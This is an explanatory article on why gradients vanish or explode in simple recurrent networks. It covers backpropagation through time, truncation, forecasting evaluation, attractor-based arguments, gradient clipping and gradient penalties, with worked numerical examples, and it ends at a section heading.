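# Vanishing and exploding gradients in simple recurrent networks, and why gated networks replaced them in forecasting

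## How a simple recurrent network forecasts and how it is trained

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as text, speech or monthly sales figures, one time step at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next, so its output can depend on everything that came before. The simplest version in common use is the simple recurrent network, also known as an Elman, plain or vanilla network. Training adjusts the network's weights by passing an error signal backwards through the time steps. Over many steps, that signal tends to shrink towards zero (vanishing gradients) or grow out of control (exploding gradients). The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add learned gates to the simple design, mainly to counter vanishing gradients, and forecasters who use recurrent networks have largely switched to them.

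Many series in forecasting are short, and a network can fit a short series closely but still predict it badly. Poor forecasts can therefore come from a failure to generalise as well as from a failure to train. The two failures have different causes, and fixing one may not help with the other.

### The task

Univariate forecasting means predicting a series from its own past values alone. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, write the problem as

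(x_{T+1}, …, x_{T+H}) = F(x_1, …, x_T) + ε

Here x_1 to x_T are the observations so far, F is the function to learn and ε is the remaining error. The forecast origin, T, is the last known time step, and the forecast horizon, H, is the number of steps to predict. With five years of monthly sales and a forecast for the coming year, T is 60 and H is 12.

### The network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, started from an ordinary network with an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and added a set of "context units". After each step the network copies its hidden values into the context units, and at the next step these feed back into the hidden layer alongside the new input. In the notation now usual, the whole design comes to two equations:

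h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

ŷ_t = V h_t + c

- x_t is the input at step t, either a single number or a vector.
- h_t is the hidden state, with one number for each hidden unit.
- W holds the recurrent weights, which connect the old hidden state to the new one.
- U holds the input weights, and b is a vector of constants, the bias.
- tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1.
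- V and c are the output weights and output bias, and ŷ_t is the forecast made at step t.

The same W, U, b, V and c apply at every step. The hidden state usually starts as a vector of zeros. (Elman's own squashing function ran from 0 to 1, and the context units started at 0.5.)

Elman's first test was a small forecasting problem on a stream of 3,000 bits. Every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched), and the other bits were random. A network with two hidden units received one bit at a time and had to predict the next. After 600 passes through the stream, its error fell at every third bit, where prediction was possible, and stayed high elsewhere. The current bit alone is not enough to predict every third bit, so the network must have been using its hidden state.

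A network with one hidden unit is small enough to run by hand. Let w = 0.5, u = 1, v = 1 and both biases be zero, and let the series, after scaling, begin 0.6, 0.2, 0.4. Starting from h_0 = 0:

- h_1 = tanh(0.5 × 0 + 0.6) = 0.537
- h_2 = tanh(0.5 × 0.537 + 0.2) = 0.437
- h_3 = tanh(0.5 × 0.437 + 0.4) = 0.550

The forecast for the fourth value is v × h_3 = 0.550. If the first value had been 0 instead of 0.6, the forecast would have been 0.461. The first value still affects the forecast two steps later, although the network no longer has it as an input.

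### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the forecasts are from the truth. A common choice is the squared error, averaged or summed over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight, and gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its own derivative:

new W = W − η ∂L/∂W

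where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The program then recomputes the forecasts and repeats the update, often over many passes through the data.

The derivatives are harder to compute for a recurrent network than for a feedforward one, which has no loops, because W acts on a hidden state that W itself helped to produce. The solution is to unroll the network into one copy per time step, with each copy feeding the next. This gives a feedforward network with one layer per time step. Unlike in an ordinary feedforward network, all the layers must share the same weights, as Bianchi, Maiorino and colleagues (2017) stress in *An overview and comparative analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Backpropagation through time applies the ordinary chain rule to this unrolled network, from the last step back to the first.

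The total derivative given by the chain rule includes indirect effects as well as direct ones. *Backpropagation Through Time* (Werbos, 1990) gives the example z_2 = 4z_1 and z_3 = 3z_1 + 5z_2. Raising z_1 by one raises z_3 by 3 directly and by another 20 through z_2, so the total derivative is 23. A recurrent weight W also affects the loss in more than one way, because a small change in W alters the computation at every time step, and each of these changes affects the loss. The gradient for W is the sum of the contributions from all the time steps.

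In symbols, let g_t be the derivative of the total loss with respect to h_t. Working backwards,

g_t = Vᵀ e_t + Wᵀ D_{t+1} g_{t+1}

∂L/∂W = Σ_t D_t g_t h_{t-1}ᵀ

where e_t is the derivative of step t's own loss with respect to the forecast ŷ_t, ᵀ marks a transposed matrix or vector, and D_t is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of tanh at step t, which equal 1 − h_t² for each unit. The first term of g_t is the error made at step t itself. The second is the error that arrives from later steps, and it passes through W and the slopes of tanh once for every step it travels.

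If the fourth value of the small series is 0.3, the forecast is 0.250 too high. The loss is half the squared error of that one forecast. The error signal in the table is D_t g_t, and multiplying it by the previous hidden state gives step t's contribution to the gradient for w.

| Step | Previous hidden state | Error signal | Contribution to the gradient for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4370 | 0.1744 | 0.0762 |
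| 2 | 0.5370 | 0.0706 | 0.0379 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0251 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.1141, so with a learning rate of 0.1, w falls from 0.5 to 0.4886. The forecast moves from 0.550 to 0.545, slightly closer to 0.3. The error signal shrinks to about a seventh of its size over two steps back, a small example of the exponential decay that causes vanishing gradients.

### Truncation

Unrolling a series of several thousand steps is slow and takes a lot of memory, since the program must keep every hidden state until the backward pass. In practice, the program usually stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, which is called truncated backpropagation through time. Stopping after a single step in the example would keep the 0.0762 and discard the 0.0379, a third of the gradient. Elman trained the original network this way, using ordinary backpropagation and treating the context values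 as given inputs. Pearlmutter's survey of training methods, *Gradient Calculations for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995), lists this shortcut as "Elman's history cutoff".

Truncating the gradient does not change the forward pass, so the hidden state still carries information from inputs before the cut. But it removes the part of the gradient that would have trained the network to keep the useful parts of that information. The network can therefore learn a dependence longer than the truncation distance only by luck or as a by-product of learning a shorter one. Unlike a vanishing gradient, truncation sets the distant contributions to exactly zero, at a distance the user chooses.

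Bianchi and colleagues describe the choice by how many steps back the error travels and how often the backward pass runs. If the pass runs every 12 months and goes back 12 months, the error from the first month in each block reaches no earlier month. If it goes back 24 months instead, that error reaches 12 months further back. They used this second pattern, going back twice as far as the interval between passes, and found it about as accurate as running a backward pass at every step, and much faster. They also suggest that going back further than one period in a periodic series may be unnecessary and can even hurt.

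### Cutting a series into examples

A single series has to supply many training examples, usually through a moving window. The window takes m consecutive values as the input and the next n values as the target, then moves forward one step and repeats. A series of N values gives N − m − n + 1 of these input-target pairs. Hewamalage and colleagues set n equal to the forecast horizon and, as one of two rules of thumb, make m 25% longer than the seasonal period. For monthly data with a yearly season and a 12-month horizon, the input is 15 months and the target is 12 months.

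In their scheme, the whole window enters the network as the vector x_t, and the hidden state links one window to the next. They chose this because a recurrent unit can retain the entire history in theory but not in practice. If the window already contains the value from the same month last year, the network does not need to carry it through 12 updates of the hidden state, and the gradient does not need to travel back through 12 steps.

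The forecaster also has to divide the series into three periods. Gradient descent sets the weights using the training period. The forecaster uses the validation period to choose everything else, such as the number of hidden units or the learning rate, and the test period to measure the final model's accuracy. With 60 months of data, months 1 to 36 could be for training, 37 to 48 for validation and 49 to 60 for testing. The training period would then yield only ten pairs, and each would share 26 of its 27 values with the next.

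That overlap is one reason the three periods must follow one another in time. If the forecaster assigned windows to them at random, near-copies of the test windows would end up in the training set. The model would also learn from months later than the ones it had to predict, which no real forecaster can do. Hewamalage and colleagues hold back the last stretch of each series for validation. Once they have chosen the settings, they retrain on all the data before the test period so that the training data includes the most recent months, which are most like the future.

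Information from the future can also leak in less visible ways. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, tested this on an artificial random walk, a series whose next value is its last value plus noise, so no method can truly beat repeating the last value. Before modelling the series, they separated it into slow and fast components. When they did this once over the whole series, including the test period, the model performed best in their comparison because the slow components contained information about where the series was heading. Even rescaling a series by its overall mean before splitting it into training and test periods leaks information in this way. The paper also describes fixed-origin tests, where the model forecasts once from a single date, and rolling-origin tests, where the date moves forward and each move gives another test.

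A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of the training data that do not recur, which raises its error on new data. With a time-ordered split, a low training error and a much higher validation error suggest overfitting, though a change in the series itself can produce the same gap. If the training error stays high, the network may be too small, the series may be mostly noise, or the gradient may not be reaching the time steps that matter.

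### Benchmarks and error measures

An error figure means little without something simple to compare it with. Three benchmarks are standard in forecasting:

- The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last observed value from the same season, so next January's forecast is last January's figure.
- Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values in which the weights fall off geometrically with age; ETS (error, trend, seasonality) is the family of such models that adds trend and seasonal terms.
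- ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts a series, usually after taking differences between successive values, as a linear function of its own recent values and recent forecast errors.

If researchers don't compare a model with a simple forecast, they can miss that the simple forecast is more accurate. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir reran Autoformer, a large neural network from 2021, on a set of exchange rates that several machine learning papers had used. At a horizon of 720 days, Autoformer's mean absolute error was 0.963, compared with 0.694 for repeating the last known value.

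Two error measures recur in the forecasting literature. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the actual value, then averages over the horizon:

SMAPE = (100% / H) × Σ |F_k − Y_k| / ((|Y_k| + |F_k|) / 2)

where F_k is the forecast and Y_k the actual value k steps ahead. It is not quite symmetric, despite its name. Against an actual value of 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. It also becomes unstable when the values are close to zero.

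*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as a better measure. MASE divides the model's mean absolute error over the horizon by that of the seasonal naive forecast over the training period (or the plain naive forecast, if the data have no season). If the model misses by 8 units on average and the seasonal naive forecast missed by 10, MASE is 0.8. A value below 1 means the model's average error was smaller than the naive forecast's on the training data.

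### A short chronology

Backpropagation is older than the simple recurrent network. Werbos dates its first practical use to 1974, for prediction in a model of nationalism and social communications. Elman's network was known before his 1990 article, since Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) credit him with it in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed how the error signal decays or grows exponentially over long sequences in a 1991 diploma thesis written in German. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi brought the problem to a wider audience in 1994 with a paper on why gradient descent has difficulty learning long-term dependencies. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, and Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced the GRU in 2014. In *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*,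 Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023) describe the GRU as a simplification of the LSTM.

Forecasters took up gated networks late. In 2017 Bianchi and colleagues found only a few applications of the LSTM to real-valued time series, although Slawek Smyl had already won the CIF 2016 forecasting competition with an LSTM. Smyl also won the much larger M4 competition in 2018, again with a recurrent network.

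## Why the error signal shrinks or grows with distance in time

In the one-unit example of the previous section, the recurrent weight times the slope of tanh came to about 0.40 on the first step back and 0.36 on the second. Over a long sequence, such factors multiply, so the error signal shrinks or grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps back.

### The gradient as a sum over earlier steps

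Take the loss at a single step t, whose error signal is g_t = Vᵀe_t. The backward recursion turns this signal into Wᵀ D_t g_t one step earlier, Wᵀ D_{t−1} Wᵀ D_t g_t two steps earlier, and so on. The matrix J_i = D_i W is the Jacobian of step i, which holds the derivatives of h_i with respect to h_{i−1}. Written with these Jacobians, the gradient of step t's loss for W is

∂L_t/∂W = Σ_{k=1}^{t} D_k (J_t J_{t−1} ⋯ J_{k+1})ᵀ g_t h_{k−1}ᵀ

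Term k is the part of the gradient that comes from using W at step k. It contains a product of t − k Jacobians, which carries the error from step t back to step k. (The product is empty when k = t.) *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) writes the gradient this way to separate the short-term terms, where k is close to t, from the long-term ones, where k is much earlier. The gradient vanishes if the long-term terms shrink exponentially as t − k grows, and explodes if they grow exponentially.

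### A single unit

With one hidden unit and no tanh, the network is h_t = w h_{t−1} + u x_t + b. Every Jacobian is w, so the product over n steps is wⁿ. Over 50 steps, a weight of 0.9 multiplies the error signal by about 0.005, and a weight of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117. The signal keeps its size only if w is 1 or −1.

Training is delicate even when w is just below 1. If the input term is constant at 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − w), whose derivative with respect to w is 1/(1 − w)². This derivative is 100 at w = 0.9 and 10,000 at w = 0.99, although no factor in any product exceeds 1. The same w acts at every step, so a small change to it has a larger effect as the memory lengthens. In *Recurrent neural networks*, Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) call this the "curse of memory".

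Putting the activation function back changes each factor from w to w times the function's slope at that step. The slope of tanh is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the unit's state is 0. The logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, has a slope of at most 1/4. With a sigmoid and a weight of 1, ten steps reduce the error signal to less than a millionth of its original size. The signal in a single sigmoid unit can grow only if the weight is above 4.

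Large weights do not reliably solve the problem, because they push a unit towards the flat ends of its activation curve. Suppose a tanh unit's previous state is 0.5 and it has no other input. The factor for the next step is then w(1 − tanh²(0.5w)). It is 0.79 for w = 1, 0.84 for w = 2 and only 0.002 for w = 10, and no weight brings it above 0.90. Hochreiter (1998), in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, makes this point for the sigmoid and adds that a higher learning rate does not help either. A higher rate scales near and distant contributions equally.

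Hochreiter also reports a test of this in which a network read one of two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols. The network had to predict the last symbol, so it needed to remember the first. Real-time recurrent learning, which computes the gradient by carrying derivatives forwards through time instead of backwards, succeeded in 78% of trials with a delay of 4 steps and a learning rate of 1, but in only 22% at a learning rate of 10. With a delay of 10 steps, it failed in every trial at all rates from 1 to 10, even after 5 million training sequences. Backpropagation through time also failed in every trial at a delay of 100 steps.

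### Many units

For a full hidden layer, the factors are matrices, so in the proof we measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. The spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W, is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Applying two matrices in turn stretches a vector by at most the product of their norms. Transposing a matrix does not change its norm.

Let γ be the largest slope the activation function can have, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. D_i is diagonal and holds only slopes, so its norm is at most γ. Therefore

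‖J_i‖ = ‖D_i W‖ ≤ ‖D_i‖ ‖W‖ ≤ γ‖W‖

Call the right-hand side η. Each step back multiplies the length of the error signal by at most η, so after t − k steps

‖(J_t J_{t−1} ⋯ J_{k+1})ᵀ g_t‖ ≤ η^{t−k} ‖g_t‖

If ‖W‖ is below 1/γ, η is below 1 and the error signal vanishes exponentially, whatever the inputs are. The threshold 1/γ is 1 for a tanh network and 4 for a sigmoid network. A tanh network with a norm of 0.9 retains at most about 0.5% of the signal after 50 steps.

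By the same inequality, the long-term terms can grow exponentially only if η exceeds 1, so ‖W‖ must exceed 1/γ for the gradient to explode. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the slopes are usually below their maximum and the error signal may not point in the direction that W stretches most. For example, a single tanh unit with w = 1.5 and no input settles at 0.86 or −0.86, where the slope is 0.26. Each step back then multiplies the signal by 0.39, so the gradient vanishes even though the weight is above 1.

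Hochreiter reached a similar bound by counting paths. In a network of n units, an error that travels q steps between two units can take n^{q−1} paths, and each path multiplies it by q weights and q slopes. In a sigmoid network, the error along every path shrinks with q if all the weights are below 4 in size. But the number of paths grows exponentially, so the sum over all paths may still not shrink. Hochreiter's guarantee requires every weight to be below 4/n in size, or 0.4 for a network of ten units. More units do not necessarily carry more error back, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

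### Norm and spectral radius

An eigenvector of W is a vector that W only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The spectral radius of W is its largest absolute eigenvalue, which is easy to confuse with its norm. In a linear network the Jacobian is W at every step, so the product over n steps is Wⁿ. If the eigenvectors of Wᵀ form a basis, the error signal splits into components along them. Each step back multiplies each component by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue comes to dominate. The signal must eventually vanish if the spectral radius is below 1, and it can explode only if the radius is above 1.

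The norm and the spectral radius can differ widely. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a single eigenvalue, 0.5, but a norm of about 10. Its nth power is 0.5ⁿ times the matrix with rows (1, 20n) and (0, 1). The norm of this power is 10.0 for n = 1 and n = 2, 3.1 for n = 5, 1.1 for n = 7, 0.6 for n = 8 and 0.0004 for n = 20. In a linear network with this W, an error signal can stay larger than its initial size for seven steps. The eigenvalue gives the correct long-run rate of decay but not the behaviour over the first few steps, which may be the only steps in a forecaster with short input sequences.

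In their 2012 preprint, Pascanu and colleagues state the condition for tanh and sigmoid networks using the largest eigenvalue instead of the norm. This leaves a gap in the proof, since an eigenvalue below 1/γ does not guarantee that ‖W‖ is below 1/γ, and the claim itself is false. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (−1, −2) gives zero when multiplied by itself, so its spectral radius is 0. If the biases of a two-unit tanh network with this matrix hold the first unit near 0, where the slope is 1, and the second near 1, where the slope is almost 0, the Jacobian is close to the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (0, 0). The error signal at the first unit then roughly doubles with every step back, because the unequal slopes undo the cancellation that made the spectral radius of W zero.

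In the 2013 version, Pascanu and colleagues corrected the condition to use the largest singular value and kept the spectral radius only for the linear case. *Enhancing Continuous Time Series Modelling with a Latent ODE-LSTM Approach* (2023) still repeats the older proof, with the largest eigenvalue. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the singular-value condition correctly. The gradient of a linear network vanishes when the spectral radius is below 1, but the survey says that it neither vanishes nor explodes.

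### How a tanh network can explode

Since tanh flattens for large inputs, a gradient can explode only if units stay on the steep part of the curve for several steps. This can happen near a boundary between two long-run outcomes. For example, a single tanh unit with w = 2 and no input has two stable resting states, 0.96 and −0.96. It settles at 0.96 if it starts at 0.001 and at −0.96 if it starts at −0.001, so a gap of 0.002 between starting points grows to 1.92.

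An attractor is a resting state that draws in nearby states, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Pascanu and colleagues argue that gradients explode when a small change in the weights or in an early state moves the network across the boundary between two basins. The loss then changes abruptly, which creates the steep walls in the loss surface that gradient clipping is meant to handle.

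### Why recent steps dominate

A vanishing gradient is rarely close to zero as a whole. The term for k = t contains no Jacobians, and the terms just before it contain only a few, so the sum can be large even when its long-term terms are negligible. El Hihi and Bengio (1995) say in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* that short-term dependencies dominate the sum.

If each step back multiplies the signal by the same factor r, with r below 1, and the contributions from each time step would otherwise be equal, then in a long sequence the share of the gradient that comes from 12 or more steps back is r¹². That share is 28% for r = 0.9, 1.4% for r = 0.7 and 0.02% for r = 0.5. With monthly data and r = 0.5, almost none of the gradient comes from a year or more back, so training does little to teach the network what to remember from that far back.

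When the distant terms of the gradient vanish, training still makes progress because each update improves how the network uses the last few values. The loss falls and then levels off, and the network ends up with a short memory. The length of the total gradient does not show this problem, so detecting it requires measuring the terms separately or comparing the error signal at early and late steps. An exploding gradient is easier to notice because the distant terms dominate the sum and make the whole gradient very large.

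### Storing a bit despite noise

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) argue that vanishing gradients are a deeper problem than a poor choice of weights. They want a network that can store information for any length of time, resist noise in later inputs and be trained in reasonable time. They conclude that a network that meets the first two requirements by storing bits in attractors can't be trained in reasonable time once the sequences are long enough.

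In the model a_t = M(a_{t−1}) + u_t, a_t is the state, M is a fixed nonlinear function and u_t is the input. The network stores a bit by keeping its state in the basin of one attractor rather than another. Any input after the bit arrives counts as noise, which could push the state into the wrong basin.

The answer depends on the Jacobian of M around the state. If its norm is above 1, some nearby states move further apart at each step, so a small disturbance can grow until it pushes the state out of the basin. If the norm is below 1 throughout a region, M is contracting there, which means that any two states in the region move closer together. Suppose the norm is at most λ, below 1, within a distance d of the path that the state would follow without noise. If the noisy state is at most d away from that path and the next input has size at most (1 − λ)d, the new distance is at most

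λd + (1 − λ)d = d

so the state never strays further than d. With λ = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the network can absorb inputs of size up to 0.1 indefinitely.

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the same Jacobians. If their norms are all at most 0.8, the derivative of a_t with respect to a_0 has norm at most 0.8ᵗ, about 0.00001 after 50 steps. A network that damps later disturbances also damps the effect of a small change in its early state, which is what the gradient measures. The derivative describes only very small changes, so it doesn't show that a large enough change could still move the state into the other basin and flip the bit.

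Bengio and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a network that has two parts, A and B. Part A must detect an event at the start of the sequence, and part B must store it until the end. Before B has learned to store anything, A's early output has little influence on the final error, so A receives almost no gradient. Once B stores the event reliably, its contracting dynamics make the gradient for A vanish.

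A single tanh neuron with a recurrent weight above 1 has two resting states and can store one bit in the sign of its state. The table gives the largest input that can never flip the sign, no matter how many times the input is repeated, and the factor that multiplies the gradient at each step back in time when the neuron is at rest.

| Recurrent weight | Resting states | Largest safe input | Gradient factor, one step | Gradient factor, ten steps |
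|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.00000002 |

Raising the weight from 1.25 to 2 makes the neuron almost seven times as resistant to noise but also makes the gradient over ten steps several hundred thousand times smaller.

### The latching experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could train this single neuron to store a bit for a long time, which they call "latching". The neuron had to finish near 0.8 for one class of sequence and near −0.8 for the other. Only the first three inputs carried information about the class, and all later inputs were random noise with a mean of zero. The researchers used gradient descent to set those first three inputs. In a real application, another part of the network would have to learn to produce these values from the same error signal.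 If gradient descent cannot find the three values directly, it cannot train that part of the network to compute them.

The first experiment used sequences of 20 steps and trained the recurrent weight as well as the inputs. The researchers trained the network 18 times for each combination of initial weight and noise level. Training was very unlikely to succeed when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small. They then fixed the noise variance at 0.2, started from a weight of 1.25, trained only the inputs and varied the sequence length. Training almost never succeeded on long sequences.

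For a neuron at rest with a weight of 1.25, the gradient is multiplied by about 0.0003 over the 17 steps between the third input and the end of a 20-step sequence, so the theory predicts failure on longer sequences. But the noise in this second experiment had a standard deviation of 0.45, well above the largest safe input at that weight, which is 0.08. The noise must often have flipped the neuron's sign and erased the bit, so the failures probably reflect lost information as well as vanishing gradients.

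A further comparison in the same paper used weaker noise, between −0.2 and 0.2, or none, on three tasks: latching, recognising which of two patterns began a sequence, and computing whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. Standard backpropagation did worse as the sequences got longer. Simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients, did well on all three tasks, though it needed about ten times as much training as the other methods. So good weights existed, but gradient descent was failing to find them. But simulated annealing also took longer to solve the latching task as the sequences got longer, so vanishing gradients may not explain all of the difficulty.

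### What the argument assumes and leaves open

The 1994 result applies to networks that store discrete bits in hyperbolic attractors, roughly those that pull in nearby states at an exponential rate. (The paper defines these attractors by eigenvalues but uses norms in its theorems, an imprecision it shares with the 2012 preprint.) Bengio and colleagues leave open whether chaotic attractors, in which the state never settles into a repeating pattern, have the same problem. They also stress that training remains possible but becomes less efficient as the dependencies lengthen. In the latching task, starting with short sequences quickly brought the weights into the right region.

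The argument also assumes that every input after the stored event is bounded noise. Pascanu and colleagues object that inputs normally drive a network, and that some should move it from one basin to another. Forecasting differs even more from the 1994 setting. A network that predicts monthly sales may need a rough memory of last year's level rather than a bit stored forever, and a signal that fades by 5% a month still has 54% of its strength after a year. The theorem applies as the distance grows without limit, so it does not establish whether the gradient is already too weak at 12 steps.

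*Learning Sequential Patterns with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Johnston, 2024) tested how closely vanishing gradients and poor learning go together. Johnston trained about 42,000 networks of seven types, plain and gated, to classify images and texts read as sequences of 500 steps or more, and compared the size of each network's error signal at the first step with its size at the last. During training, this ratio alone explained only 0.4% of the variation in accuracy. A statistical model based on the network type, learning rate, dataset and other settings explained 70.1%, and adding the ratio raised this to 70.5%. Johnston concludes that the learning rate substantially affects whether a network learns long-term dependencies, and that vanishing gradients explain little.

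The results for the most extreme cases fit the older view better. In 6,472 networks, the first-step signal at the end of training was more than 10⁴⁰ times smaller than the last-step signal. Of these networks, 61% were in the bottom quarter for accuracy on their task, and fewer than 3% were in the top quarter. Most of the tasks also do not test distant dependence on its own, because useful information is spread along the whole sequence and a network may do well using only the later part. The exception is a set of tasks with 1,000 steps of pure noise after the real data. On those tasks, only 8 of the 1,897 networks with such extreme vanishing reached the top quarter.

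Johnston also trained a plain network with four hidden units to remember one particular symbol in a random sequence of 40 symbols. Johnston then froze the recurrent weights and retrained only the output layer, and the network did the same task on sequences of up to 800 steps with less than 1% error. Johnston reports that the network's dynamics did not match a hyperbolic attractor, so a plain network can sometimes learn a kind of long memory that the 1994 theorem does not cover.

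## Repairs that keep the plain network

Exploding gradients can be repaired with little computation in almost any recurrent network. The repairs for vanishing gradients are less satisfactory, because changes that help a plain network retain information tend to make it worse at discarding it.

### How a small weight change builds a wall

The tanh unit from the previous section, with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input, settles near 0.96 or −0.96 depending on which side of 0 it starts. If the unit starts at 0, a small change in its bias b can also determine where it settles. With b = 0.001, the state is 0.03 after five steps and eventually settles near 0.96, while with b = −0.001 it settles near −0.96.

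If the target is 0.96 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is almost zero for the first bias and about 1.8 for the second. A graph of the loss against b has two nearly flat stretches with a steep wall between them. The wall is steepest at b = 0, where the state stays at 0 and the slope of tanh is 1. The derivative of the state with respect to b there is 2ᵗ − 1 after t steps, which is 1,023 for 10 steps and about a million for 20.

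A weight change can also create or destroy an attractor, which is called a bifurcation. For example, a sigmoid unit with a recurrent weight of 5 has two attractors if its bias is between about −2.66 and −2.34, and only one otherwise. Kenji Doya suggested in 1993 that bifurcations make gradients explode. Pascanu and colleagues object that moving the bias past either of these values changes nothing if the state is in the basin of the attractor that survives. The state can also cross the boundary between the two basins at any bias in the interval, without a bifurcation. They conclude that a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for gradients to explode.

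### Gradient clipping

Gradient descent relies on the slope at the current weights being a fair guide to the loss one step away, which it isn't near a wall in the loss surface. In a linear unit with no input, x_t = wᵗx_0, so the derivative of x_t with respect to w is t wᵗ⁻¹x_0. With x_0 = 1 and t = 50, this derivative is 0.29 at w = 0.9, 50 at w = 1 and about 5,300 at w = 1.1. The second derivative at w = 1.1 is about 238,000, so the slope changes very quickly with w. Pascanu and colleagues conjecture that in recurrent networks generally, when the gradient explodes, the curvature explodes in the same direction.

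Their repair, gradient clipping, limits the length of the gradient g to a threshold θ:

if ‖g‖ ≥ θ, replace g with (θ / ‖g‖) g

Clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction. Suppose w = 1.1 in the linear unit, so x_50 is 117.39, and the target is 116.39. The error is 1, and if the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is about 5,300. The table compares one step with and without clipping, for a learning rate of 0.0001 and a threshold of 1.

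| | Gradient used | New w | New x_50 | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 5,336 | 0.566 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | −116.39 |
| With clipping | 1 | 1.0999 | 116.86 | 0.47 |

Without clipping, the exploding gradient carries w over the wall to a point where the gradient nearly vanishes, at about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so training stalls. The clipped step roughly halves the error, and the next one reduces it to −0.06. After that, w alternates between the same two values because every clipped gradient has the same length. Getting closer would require a smaller learning rate.

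Tomas Mikolov, one of the paper's authors, had earlier clipped each entry of the gradient separately, which can change the gradient's direction. With a threshold of 6, this turns the gradient (30, 4) into (6, 4), while clipping by length turns it into (5.9, 0.8). The paper reports that the two methods behave similarly in practice. It recommends choosing the threshold by looking at the average gradient length over many updates, and reports that training was not very sensitive to the exact value.

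An alternative is to penalise large recurrent weights, which can keep the spectral radius below 1. But the network then has a single attractor at the origin, and everything it stores fades exponentially. Clipping avoids this problem because it changes only the training step and does not limit the weights.

Clipping also lowers the training error, as expected of a method that improves optimisation. A method that reduces overfitting would more typically raise the training loss while lowering the test loss. Pascanu and colleagues trained a plain network to predict the next notes in Nottingham, a collection of folk tunes. With the other settings unchanged, clipping reduced the training loss from 3.67 to 3.21 and the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48. Clipping lowered both losses on English text too, but the clipped network used a learning rate ten times higher, so the improvement may not be due to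 clipping alone.

Gradient clipping never increases the gradient's norm, so it cannot restore vanished terms from distant time steps. When distant terms explode, clipping scales down the useful recent terms as well.

### A penalty on lost error signal

For vanishing gradients, the same paper adds a penalty to the loss. In the notation of the previous section, the error signal g_{k+1} becomes J_{k+1}ᵀg_{k+1} after one step back, and the penalty is

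Ω = Σ_k ( ‖J_{k+1}ᵀ g_{k+1}‖ / ‖g_{k+1}‖ − 1 )²

A step that leaves the error signal's length unchanged adds nothing to the penalty, one that halves it adds 0.25, and one that doubles it adds 1. The penalty applies only to the direction in which the error signal points, so the network can still shrink signals in other directions.

Gradient descent might not find such weights without the penalty. A network that becomes more sensitive to its early inputs also becomes more sensitive to the irrelevant ones among them, so its error rises at first. It can learn to ignore the irrelevant inputs only once an error signal reaches them. The penalty pushes the network through this period of higher error.

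Pascanu and colleagues tested the method on the temporal-order problem. The network reads a long sequence of random distractor symbols with an A or a B at two places, one near the start and one near the middle. At the end it must report which ordered pair the sequence contained: AA, AB, BA or BB. The network had 50 hidden units, and a run counted as a success if the error was at most 1% on 10,000 test sequences.

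Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with clipping both failed on sequences longer than about 20 steps, though clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, where vanishing gradients were not yet the obstacle. With clipping and the penalty together, every run succeeded at lengths up to 200. A single network handled all lengths from 50 to 200 and also worked on sequences of up to 400 steps. On a harder task, in which the network had to carry the first symbol past up to 200 random ones drawn from a large set, the combined method succeeded in only one of eight runs.

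The penalty moves the network away from its attractors and closer to the boundaries between basins, which makes explosions more likely and clipping more important. It also seems to favour long-term patterns over short-term ones. In the music experiments, the researchers reduced its weight as training went on so the network could make better use of recent notes. On a set of piano pieces, using the penalty with clipping, rather than clipping alone, raised the training loss from 6.81 to 7.01 but lowered the test loss from 7.53 to 7.46, so the penalty can also act as a regulariser.

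*Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) uses a penalty that pushes each selected hidden unit's linear connection to itself towards 1 and its connections with the rest of the network towards 0. If the penalty is strong enough, the error signal passes through these units almost unchanged, but the units are nearly cut off from the information they might need to remember.

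### Starting from the identity matrix

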